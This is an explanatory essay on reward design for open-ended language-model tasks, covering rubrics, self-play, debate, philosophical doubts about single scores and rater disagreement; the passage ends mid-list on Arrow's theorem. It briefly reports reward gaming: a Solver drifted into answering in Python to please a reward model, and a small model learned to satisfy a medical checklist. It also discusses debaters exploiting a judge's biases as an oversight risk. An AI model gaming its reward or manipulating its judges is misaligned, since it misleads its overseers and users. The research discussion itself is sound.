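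The team trained an eight-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, with rubrics from GPT-5. This raised its score on ResearchQA, a test of long research answers, from 69.9 to 73.7. None of the other models in the comparison scored above 69.9, although some had used 25,000 or 90,000 examples. Rubrics with more criteria helped on research tasks, where a good answer covers many points, but compact rubrics were better for exam-style questions.

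The team also let the model write the rubrics for its own next round of training. After three rounds, the small model beat the version trained on GPT-5's rubrics on two broad knowledge tests. The researchers then deliberately ran too many rounds with a larger model. Its score on research tasks dropped from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down completely in the fifth. They found an early sign of the collapse in the rewards, which bunched near 0 or 1 a round before performance fell.

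For the job question, a research step could find out how long the notice period is, whether the person would lose a bonus by leaving in November, and how people in similar positions fared after resigning. This partly answers Silver and Sutton's complaint that raters judge a proposal before anyone has tried it, because a rubric can include findings from published follow-up studies of people who did. But it can't account for effects nobody has studied, such as those of an unusual training programme that only the model has thought of. A search also won't show how much this person minds a lower salary.

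### Contests between models

In chess, a program can play against itself, and the rules determine who won. Several teams have tried to reproduce this for language, and they have had much more success creating an opponent than rules that determine the winner.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles, a Challenger that writes requests and a Solver that answers them. The Solver is trained to get as high a reward as possible for its answers, and the Challenger is trained to write requests for which that reward will be low. The Solver writes several answers to each request. Each answer earns credit for beating the group's average, and the Challenger earns more when that average is low. The Challenger's requests became harder during training. After 500 rounds it wrote a request about Montessori classrooms, and after 1,000 it requested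 instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a single scuba tank.

The rules of the game don't determine R, which in the experiments came from a ready-made reward model in the Skywork series. Jia and colleagues report that a larger model in that series learned from 26 million preference pairs, so the method, though described as free of data, relies on a standard for good answers that was learned from a great deal of data. With a different reward model, the game degenerated and the Solver began answering most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. To fix this, the team added a second score, in which a copy of the original model awards up to seven points for qualities such as clarity and completeness. Both players receive these points, so the game is no longer strictly a contest.

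After this training, the model's answers beat those of its original version in 40.6% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. The original would win a third of comparisons against itself and tie another third. Ordinary training on Alpaca, an existing collection of requests, achieved 40.9%. Self-play therefore replaced the existing requests with almost no loss in win rate, but the judgement of the answers still came from outside the self-play.

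*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no outside reward model. It starts with three copies of one model, trains two of them as Challenger and Solver, and leaves the third unchanged as the Judge.

1. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, which may call for a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing.
2. The Judge rejects tasks that are vague or have nothing to do with the article. For the rest, it writes a rubric from the article.
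3. The Solver, which never sees the article, searches for information and answers. The Judge grades the answer by the rubric, with a deduction if it is too long.
4. The Challenger earns most when the Solver's average grade g is one half. Its reward for difficulty is 1 − 2|g − ½|, which falls to zero if the Solver fails completely or gets everything right.

The Challenger therefore acts more like a teacher who sets work at the right level than like an opponent. The Judge provides the signal, and its main advantage is that it has read the article. A model can usefully grade another model of equal ability if it has the source and the other has to find the information.

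The table shows the average score on eight open-ended tests, and separately the score on the creative writing test, for three starting models. The comparison group trained on about 9,000 requests that other researchers had collected.

| Starting model | Before, all eight | Collected requests | SCOPE | Before, creative writing | Collected requests | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 |
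| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 24.9 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 |

SCOPE roughly matched training on collected requests overall and did better on creative writing, where the collected requests made two of the three models worse. All three SCOPE models improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions, though they had not been trained on any. This is stronger evidence than the open-ended scores because factual questions have right answers. Another language model did all the grading on the open-ended tests, so the creative writing results show only that one model scored the stories higher, not that readers would prefer them.

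The method of hiding a document from the Solver is hard to apply to the person with the job. The Judge would need to know something about this person's future that the Solver had to work out, and no article contains that information.

### Debate

An older proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), uses a contest between two agents to give a human judge evidence, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. The agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the human decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, a program can train by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. After training, an agent can give its opening answer without a debate.

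The plan rests on a claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168, and the judge can only add and test single numbers. Alice must say how many of the primes are below 500 and how many are above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two figures is wrong, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that range the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test, so Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

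Irving and colleagues show that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest abilities could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. They call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it. Their one experiment with trained judges used images of handwritten digits. A network that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two players, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing the pixels. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and couldn't change it later or lie about a pixel.

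There was a right answer in both cases. The paper's example of choosing a holiday is closer to advice. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Each statement tells the judge something they had forgotten or didn't know. A debate about leaving the job could do the same, with one agent pointing out that a large bonus is due in March and the other that the person can wait until then to resign.

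But the argument for the holiday debate assumes that the judge can rank any two destinations once they know the facts. Irving and colleagues allow an agent to argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Suppose the facts about the job are settled and the only question left is whether more time with the children is worth a fifth of the salary. The agents then have nothing left to reveal, so the person decides, and the verdict is only as good as the person's preference. Irving and colleagues' main worry was also about facts. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debater could exploit that.

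Later versions of debate refine the rules but keep a judge at the end. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the first player's payoff as the probability that the verifier accepts its case, and in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) human judgement still provides the reward for both players. Since people can't watch millions of debates, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict their verdicts, so a reward model would judge most of the games. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems are two-player zero-sum games by default. Chess players agree on the rules before they start, but a designer would have to choose the rules for a debate over an assistant's work.

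### Why a flawed score might be good enough

All these scores are imperfect, and their builders know it. The best general argument for using them anyway is that training requires less of a score than people suppose.

GRPO, which most of these systems use in some form, compares an answer only with others in its group. If R is an answer's reward, the algorithm uses (R − group average) / group standard deviation, so adding ten points to every reward, or doubling them all, changes nothing. The score therefore has to rank better answers above worse ones, but it doesn't have to measure how good a piece of advice is. The ranking also needs to be right only for answers the model might write, so the score can be very wrong about a string of repeated "the"s if the model never produces one.

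Training methods usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts away from that of a reference model, normally the one it started as. Kuba and colleagues found this penalty pivotal because it also stopped the Challenger from writing meaningless strings that the Solver couldn't answer. However, the penalty holds back good departures from the reference model as well as bad ones.

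Within a limited range, a rubric helps a judge rank answers. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges on 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer 36% of the time without a rubric, which is worse than chance, and 75% of the time with one. All nine judges improved, though the best still got about one pair in six wrong.

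Rubrics need rewriting as the model learns, because its range of answers shifts. If every answer about the job now asks about savings, that criterion no longer separates good answers from bad, and the author has to find one that does. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically for a collection of about 110,000 rubrics. A model studies two excellent answers, looks for what makes an answer exceptional, and adds criteria for it. For example, it might add to "Is the code correct?" a check that the code handles an unusual input without slowing down. The team also rewrote the rubrics for the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used, and trained the same model once with the old rubrics and once with the new. The new rubrics raised its score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, from 47.7 to 62.1.

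Li and colleagues also report that their fourteen-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, 69.3 to 67.2. The version they trained on science questions scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7. The small model is more likely to have learned to cover the items on a medical checklist than to have learned more medicine. That may still be useful, since a doctor's checklist exists for good reasons.

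However, checking whether a score ranks answers correctly, or whether a rewrite has improved it, requires a better test than the score itself. Jia and colleagues used 2,000 human comparisons as that test, and Li and colleagues used the physicians' criteria. For advice about a job, the available test is people's opinion of the advice before anyone has followed it, so a rubric can be improved only until it agrees with that opinion. The failed fourth round in the experiment by Mei and colleagues shows how quickly the process can go wrong when the model being trained also writes the test. A later section covers how models exploit such scores. Ranking answers "correctly" also assumes that they have one right order, which the two rubrics for the job question give some reason to doubt.

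Researchers have so far mostly avoided these difficulties. Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play with language models and found them concentrated in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the answer. They see this as an example of Wei's rule that models are easier to train on tasks whose answers are easier to check. They add that even the difficulty of an open-ended task is hard to define, because there is no success rate to measure. SCOPE uses the Judge's grades to measure difficulty, and the method worked for three rounds with models of seven or eight billion parameters.

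## The view that there is no single score to find

People who propose sensors, rubrics or contests between models assume that a good score for advice or stories exists and that the task is to find or build it. Some philosophers, planners and computer scientists doubt this. Most of their arguments are older than today's language models and concern sport, motorways, art and careers. The arguments would still apply if people could observe every outcome, so better measurement alone can't answer them.

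### Why games are easy to score

In *The Elements of Sport*, the philosopher Bernard Suits (1973) asks what separates games from other activities. He starts with a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball being in a cup. He calls it the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus* (game), and says it must be "a specific achievable state of affairs". The rules then forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a boxer may not shoot his opponent to keep him down for a count of ten. Players accept these restrictions just because the activity couldn't exist without them. Suits also gives a shorter definition, that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

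He illustrates this with two travellers going from A to C. The fastest route runs through B, but a rule forbids it. Smith, who wants to hear a concert at C, finds the rule absurd and sets out to have it revoked. Jones supports the rule because he is in a race, and he has no particular interest in being at C. If the musicians cancel the concert, Smith has no reason to go on, but Jones keeps running. C could turn out to be the wrong destination for Smith because he was going there only for the concert, but it could not for Jones, who was going there only because the race ended there.

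A person who asks whether to leave a job is in Smith's position. Higher pay, or a good rating of the advice, matters only because of what it should bring. Suits remarks that any achievable state of affairs could become the goal of a game, given enough ingenuity. A developer can therefore make a game out of giving advice, for instance by awarding a point whenever the user types "thanks". A system might become superb at this game even though the people who asked for help never agreed to play it.

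C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, writes in *Games and the Art of Agency* that game designers specify the player's goals and abilities as well as the obstacles. He thinks this makes games a distinctive art. According to a description of his book *Games: Agency as Art* on the site For Work / Against Work, the danger is that games can be a "fantasy of value clarity" and tempt people to oversimplify what they care about outside them.

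Nguyen (2024) describes in *Value Capture* how a relative planned a long European holiday with two old friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and the simple version comes to dominate the person's reasoning.

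This is an anecdote, and Nguyen is only guessing when he says that the friends never consciously decided to put steps first. A step count may also serve people well if they chose it for a reason and would give it up for an opera. His broader argument concerns the fact that a game result is fixed in advance. He holds that people keep working out what their values amount to as they live by them, and that those who adopt a ready-made measure get their values "off the rack". A fitness score fixed in January leaves out whatever the person learns about fitness by June. Silver and Sutton's scheme, in which the user's feedback revises the reward, partly answers this objection, as long as the user still cares about something besides the number.

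### Motorways and skittles

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning, made a similar contrast between games and public policy in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973). They call finding checkmate in five moves a tame problem, because anyone can tell whether a proposed solution works. Routing a motorway or reducing crime is a wicked problem. It has no definite end, so planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience. Solutions to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false. Every attempt also has lasting effects, since a city can't build a motorway as a trial and then restore the neighbourhood.

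Leaving a job is wicked in most of these ways. Running the shop for a month looks tame only because the owner has set an end date, though the shop will still have to deal with its suppliers afterwards. But Rittel and Webber's claim leaves some room for a score. If solutions are better or worse, somebody can rank them, and a method such as GRPO needs only a ranking. Rittel and Webber deny that a pluralistic society has an undisputable public good or an objective definition of equity that would make one ranking binding on everyone. This is less of a problem when someone is deciding whether to leave a job, because the decision may affect only a few people.

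In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie explained why such disagreements can last. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or official judges, where the title belongs to the team that plays best. One team concentrates on speed, and others on direction, height, swerve or spin. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is the effective champion. But supporters of the other teams don't conclude that it plays best, and they keep trying to win people over to their own team and its idea of good bowling.

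Gallie thought that people use the terms art, democracy and social justice to praise achievements with several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders of importance. What counts as a good example also changes with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Argument can't settle the resulting disputes, though each side has respectable arguments and evidence. A good short story seems to fit this description. Some readers care most about the plot and others about the sentences, and much of what critics admired by 1930 would have scored poorly on a careful editor's rubric from 1900. Regular updates to the rubric help, but they can reward a new virtue only after somebody has recognised it.

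Gallie considered whether the teams in his example are simply playing different games, one of fast bowling and one of straight bowling, and would stop quarrelling if they noticed. He answered that they all acknowledge the same model of play, handed down from an earlier team or tradition, and disagree about what was best in it. The same question applies to the two rubrics for the job question, one suited to a counsellor and the other to an old friend. If counselling and friendly advice are different services, the dispute ends when the person says which they want, and each service can have its own score. The dispute persists only if both rubrics are meant to describe what a good adviser does. A clearer request would probably resolve much everyday disagreement about helpfulness. It probably wouldn't resolve disagreement about stories, because readers don't know what they want from a story until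 somebody has written it.

Contested standards don't prevent training. The speed team could measure the speed of its balls and improve every week, but it would have no grounds for saying that the faster team was therefore the better one. Gallie also suspected that rivalry between the teams might develop the game further than agreement would, which is a reason to be wary of a single score shared by all developers.

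### Two jobs on a par

Gallie's disputes take place between people, but Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices, argues that a single well-informed person can face options that can't be ranked on any scale. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she asks how one would compare a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Philosophers usually assume that if two things are comparable, the first is better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. Chang proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par".

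Her small-improvement argument applies to the person with the job. Suppose the current job, S, pays £50,000 and gets them home at seven, while the alternative, L, pays £40,000 and gets them home at four. They know all the facts, have thought it through, and judge neither job better. The employer then offers another £500 a year to stay, which turns S into a slightly better job, S+.

1. S+ is better than S, since it is the same job with more money.
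2. If S and L were equally good, S+ would therefore be better than L.
3. The person doesn't find S+ better than L. The £500 leaves them exactly where they were.
4. So S and L are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

No set of numbers can reproduce these judgements. If S and L get different numbers, one job comes out better. If they get the same number, S+ must score higher than L, because it scores higher than S.

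Chang's other argument, the Chaining Argument, is meant to show that the jobs are still comparable. A job that pays £15,000 and gets the person home at seven is plainly worse than L. Raising its pay by £100 at a time eventually turns it into S. No single rise of £100 seems to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so S and L should be comparable too. This has the same form as the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, and it invites the same suspicion that many small steps can add up to a change that no single step seems to make.

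A more serious rival explanation for the answers in the small-improvement argument is that the person doesn't know which job is better. Suppose one job is better by an amount that could be worth anything up to £10,000. An extra £500 would then rarely settle the matter, and the person would give the same answers that the argument relies on. More information, such as a month's trial of the shorter day, should eventually help someone who is merely ignorant, but it shouldn't remove parity. Nobody can run that test on a whole career, though. Since both explanations predict the same choices, developers can't easily tell them apart using the comparisons they fit reward models to.

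According to Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), parity causes trouble for machines in particular because it isn't transitive. In the jobs example, S+ is on a par with L, and L is on a par with S, but S+ is better than S. A system that recorded "on a par" as a tie would contradict itself.

One way out is to keep pay and time as separate numbers. S+ then beats S, because it pays more and takes the same time, while neither S+ nor S beats L on both counts, which is the pattern Chang describes. But Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on such multi-objective methods still can't identify incommensurable options. One possible reason is that a job that pays £1 more than L but takes up every weekend also beats L on one count and loses on the other, yet nobody would find that choice hard. Comparing pay and time separately shows that there is a trade-off, but not whether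 it is difficult.

### What a single reward assumes

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one number, the reward, received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a single reward represents someone's preferences between sequences of events, and between gambles over such sequences, if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

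| Condition | What it requires | A goal that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Choosing between jobs on a par |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The same choice, if "on a par" counts as a tie |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third never reverses a preference | Profit, with a limit on the average number of misled customers |
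| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Profit, without ever misleading a customer |
| Temporal indifference | An opening step scales the difference between two continuations by a factor that depends only on that step | Keeping a promise made earlier |

When the conditions hold, the value u of a sequence that begins with step t and continues with h is

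u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the discount on everything after it.

A failure of the last condition is fairly easy to repair. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the present situation. Keeping a promise is a simple example, since it depends on what somebody said earlier. Letting the reward depend on the history solves this, and a judge model that reads the whole conversation already has that history.

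The two conditions about gambles matter for an agent with rules to follow. Suppose the shop's owner wants as much profit as possible while misleading no more than one customer a month on average. Plan A earns £1,000 and misleads one customer. Plan B earns £3,000 but misleads two, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the shop follows the plan or closes for the month, earning nothing and misleading nobody. With A, the gamble averages £500 and half a customer misled. With B, it averages £1,500 and one customer misled, which is within the limit, so the owner now prefers B. Combining each plan with the same chance of closing has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure.

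An absolute rule against misleading anyone breaks continuity instead. The owner prefers an honest £1,000 to a gamble on £2,000 with any chance of deceit, however small, so no probability makes the two options equally good. A single reward can only approximate the rule with a large penalty. If the agent lost a million points for each deception and earned one for each pound of profit, it would still accept a one-in-two-thousand chance of deceiving someone for another £1,000. But an owner who accepted no risk of misleading anyone could never open the shop. Most people who say "never" probably mean that deception is very bad but not infinitely bad, which a reward can express.

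Completeness is harder to fix. Bowling and colleagues point out that it allows a person to be equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, but they distinguish this from having no preference between them. They cite Chang on comparing justice with mercy, and they don't claim that every goal satisfies completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can therefore encode only goals that exclude incomparability and incommensurability.

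*Reward is enough* argues that one number can hold a weighted combination of objectives, and it treats methods that keep objectives apart as solutions for special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply, disputes this. The theorem logically supports the reply, but only evidence about people can show how often the gap matters in practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments that found gaps in people's preferences.

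### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to stop treating preferences as the starting point. A preference only ranks two options and doesn't show why someone holds it. People build preferences out of richer ideas such as honesty, health or humour. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each of these ideas, combines the evaluations as far as possible, and then acts. Combining them can fail, as in their example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom.

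They accept that a learned reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put everything on one scale. For a general assistant, they propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards that fit its role. Different systems would have different standards, as doctors and estate agents do.

On the job question, such standards might require the assistant to ask about savings and dependants, say what it doesn't know, serve only the person's interests, and leave the decision to them. An adviser can do all this whether S is better than L, worse, or on a par with it. People already judge professionals largely in this way. For example, they don't assume that a doctor treated a patient badly just because the patient died.

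Role standards avoid the need to rank lives, but they test conduct, so they aren't a win condition in the sense used here. If they work as a pass mark, every answer that passes earns the same reward. GRPO rewards an answer only for beating its group's average, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer passes. AlphaZero could keep improving because a better move could always win another game, but a system trained to be an acceptable adviser might stop improving once it is acceptable, which some people would welcome.

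Developers' published guidance for their models is closer to role standards than to a score. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement, backed by a short list of absolute prohibitions. It uses the conduct of a conscientious professional as a guide and treats a user's long-term interests as part of helpfulness. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on authority. OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. Much of the rest consists of defaults that users can often change. The model should still look for the intention behind a request. Neither company gives weights for trading candour against kindness, so whoever applies the document has to weigh them.

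### Does refusing a score only hide it?

The main reply to everyone in this section is that training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so something has to determine which. If developers don't write down how to weigh warmth against caution, the habits of their raters or the quirks of a judge model will determine the balance, and nobody will be able to look it up. The same problem arises when a judge model grades answers by a role document and two of the document's standards conflict.

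*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains agents to search for information before answering, states explicitly how it weighs answer quality against search progress. The reward is F + 0.25P, where F measures how well the final answer matches the correct one and P measures progress in finding the right material. Both run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always beats a worthless one, but the coefficient can decide between answers that are closer in quality. An answer with F = 0.6 and no search progress scores 0.60, while a worse answer with F = 0.4 and full progress scores 0.65. Before training with the combined reward, the researchers tried several coefficients on thousands of saved attempts and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers. Because the coefficient is written down, people can object to it, which they couldn't do if a rater made the same trade-off by instinct.

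Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that any representation of preferences has drawbacks and that reward functions are useful because they are compact. The reply does show that a developer cannot avoid trade-offs by writing standards in prose.

A reward model's ability to put answers in order doesn't show that the order means anything where judges had no preference. A rater who finds two answers on a par but has to choose one will choose on a whim, and the choice will be used in training as slight evidence of quality. Developers can let raters decline to choose and leave those pairs out. The reward model will still score both answers, but the difference between the scores won't reflect anyone's judgement. Training needs a score for every answer, but that isn't evidence that every answer has a place on one scale.

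The reply is also strong only when applied to answers. The score has to rank pieces of advice, which is much easier than ranking the lives that might follow from them. An answer that sets out both jobs fairly, points out that £500 is unlikely to settle the matter and asks what the person would miss most could earn the highest score without ranking S and L. But answers can be on a par too, and the counsellor's and the friend's may be an example. Correcting a spelling mistake in the counsellor's answer would improve it, though hardly enough to make it better than the friend's. A developer can offer both answers and let the person choose, but would then have two scores instead of one.

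The damage from an arbitrary order therefore depends on how often such cases arise. If informed people nearly always prefer the same answer or story, a single score will mislead only in a few cases. Comparing the preferences of real readers can show whether they agree that often.

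## Do people agree on which answer or story is better?

Developers often have several people compare the same two answers, then train models on only the combined verdict. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two such datasets. Most of the requests came from real conversations with chatbots.

In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could declare a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and researchers compared the scores for about 12,000 pairs. For both datasets, they counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater saw at most a slight difference. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters significantly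 preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Two people who know the rules of chess would score 1 if asked who won a series of finished games. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so measuring agreement on that version would give too high a figure.

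### Noise and settled difference

Raters can disagree because some make mistakes or because they want different things. Suppose everyone would prefer answer A after careful thought, but each rater makes a mistake one time in five. The majority of three raters picks A 90% of the time, and the majority of nine picks it 98% of the time. Now suppose that 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. Ten thousand raters would measure the split very precisely, but 40% of people would still prefer B. A majority vote would pick A in both cases.

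Four votes on one pair can't show which case it is, so Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements to look for reasons. They listed ten causes from 100 divided pairs in each collection, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each. A disagreement could have several causes. The table leaves out three of the smaller causes, which concern safety and refusals.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
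|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that individual preferences and vague requests cause more than three quarters of the disagreements. The evidence is only suggestive, because the labellers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa was just under 0.6), and finding a sensible reason for a choice doesn't prove that the rater would make it again. Showing the same raters the same pairs a month later would be a better test. Of the causes listed, mistakes in an answer are the closest to noise, because one rater may notice an error that another misses.

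Much of the remaining disagreement looks easy to resolve. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53. The person could say in a few words which length they wanted, or the model could ask. But Zhang and colleagues found that judge models consistently pick a winner when people disagree about which answer is better, and penalise models that ask for clarification.

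Reward models have a similar fault. The team trained one on the combined HelpSteer2 scores, and its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. The team did better with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, because a wide range can signal that people will disagree.

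### Who the raters are

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied differences between people by having 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, talk with 21 language models about subjects of their choice. Each person was asked to hold two ordinary conversations, two about something they valued, and two about something controversial. In each conversation, they rated up to four models' answers to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

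The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and what they had talked about. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since random samples of 100 people were enough to reorder the top ten. But differences remained even among people who had asked nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists.

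In the representative American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others. A model with no advantage would have a 25% chance, so people's preferences clearly overlapped, but more than half the time people preferred one of the other three.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each choose one model for everybody. Larger representative panels usually chose better, as expected if part of the problem is noise. All-male panels tended to choose worse for the American sample as a whole. Panels of 100 white people chose well for the average participant but left non-white participants worse off than a representative panel did, which hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't fix.

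These results probably overstate how much people disagree in everyday use, because the study steered two thirds of the conversations towards values and controversy. People may well agree more about which answer is better when they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

### Three groups and a circle

Disagreement causes a further problem when there are more than two answers. Suppose a model writes three replies to the person who wonders whether to leave their job. Reply A asks good questions and lets them decide, B gives a plan for finding other work before resigning, and C tells them to leave.

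- 40% of raters rank the replies A, B, C.
- 35% rank them B, C, A.
- 25% rank them C, A, B.

Although each rater is consistent, the majority preferences form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. A beats B by 65% to 35%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

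A reward model still has to give each reply a score. If raters compare every pair equally often, the usual fitting method chooses scores that predict each reply's total wins, so the replies are ranked by their average win rate. A wins 65% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, an average of 52.5%. B averages 55% and C 42.5%. B comes first because it wins 75% of its comparisons with C, although a clear majority prefers A to B.

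The fitted scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. The table shows how badly they predict the votes.

| Contest | Raters who prefer the first reply | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 48% |
| B against C | 75% | 58% |
| C against A | 60% | 43% |

The model gets the winner of two contests wrong, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute this to hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model. Here the reward model is given the request and the reply but not the rater's group. They prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their average share of wins against all the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives each option points for its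 place in each voter's ranking.

The Borda count is a reasonable rule, but few developers choose it knowingly, and its result can change without any rater changing their mind, because it depends on details unrelated to quality. If the developer collects twice as many comparisons between A and B as between each of the other pairs, A comes first. A also comes first if the model writes a fourth reply that is B with one comma moved. A then gets credit for beating two versions of B, so its average rises to 56.7%, while B's falls to 53.3%.

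Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If a quarter of the first group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first, as they wanted. If the whole group did it, C, the reply they like least, would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea of hidden context on real data from Anthropic. Some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful. A standard reward model was trained on both sets of choices, without labels showing which question each rater had answered. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices made this mistake 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

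The team then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This model scored the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time and was almost as accurate about helpfulness as the standard model trained on both sets (66% against 68%). The wide ranges reflected the conflict between the two questions, although nobody had labelled it.

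### How common are cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair of answers is tied, a reward model can match the majority's choice on every pair exactly when those choices contain no cycles. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and raters can divide among these rankings in any proportions. When the researchers sampled these proportions at random, about 6% of the samples produced a cycle. They also prove that the chance of a cycle quickly approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, even when people tend to favour some answers over others.

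These results describe imaginary populations, in a model that limits how much better one answer can be than another. A real set may contain an answer that everyone can see is wrong. A cycle among mediocre answers is also harmless if one good answer beats them all. But Liu and colleagues show that such an overall winner also becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, though more slowly. With three raters, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

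Language models' choices also contain cycles, which matters when models act as judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that these cycles can arise because a model uses different consistent rankings at different times, so they aren't necessarily random errors. The model's rankings play the same role as the three groups' rankings in the job example.

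### Arrow's theorem

A developer might hope for a better formula that turns any set of opinions into one sensible ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that there are limits to this. He considered methods that meet four conditions:

1. The method works whatever rankings people hold.
2. It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
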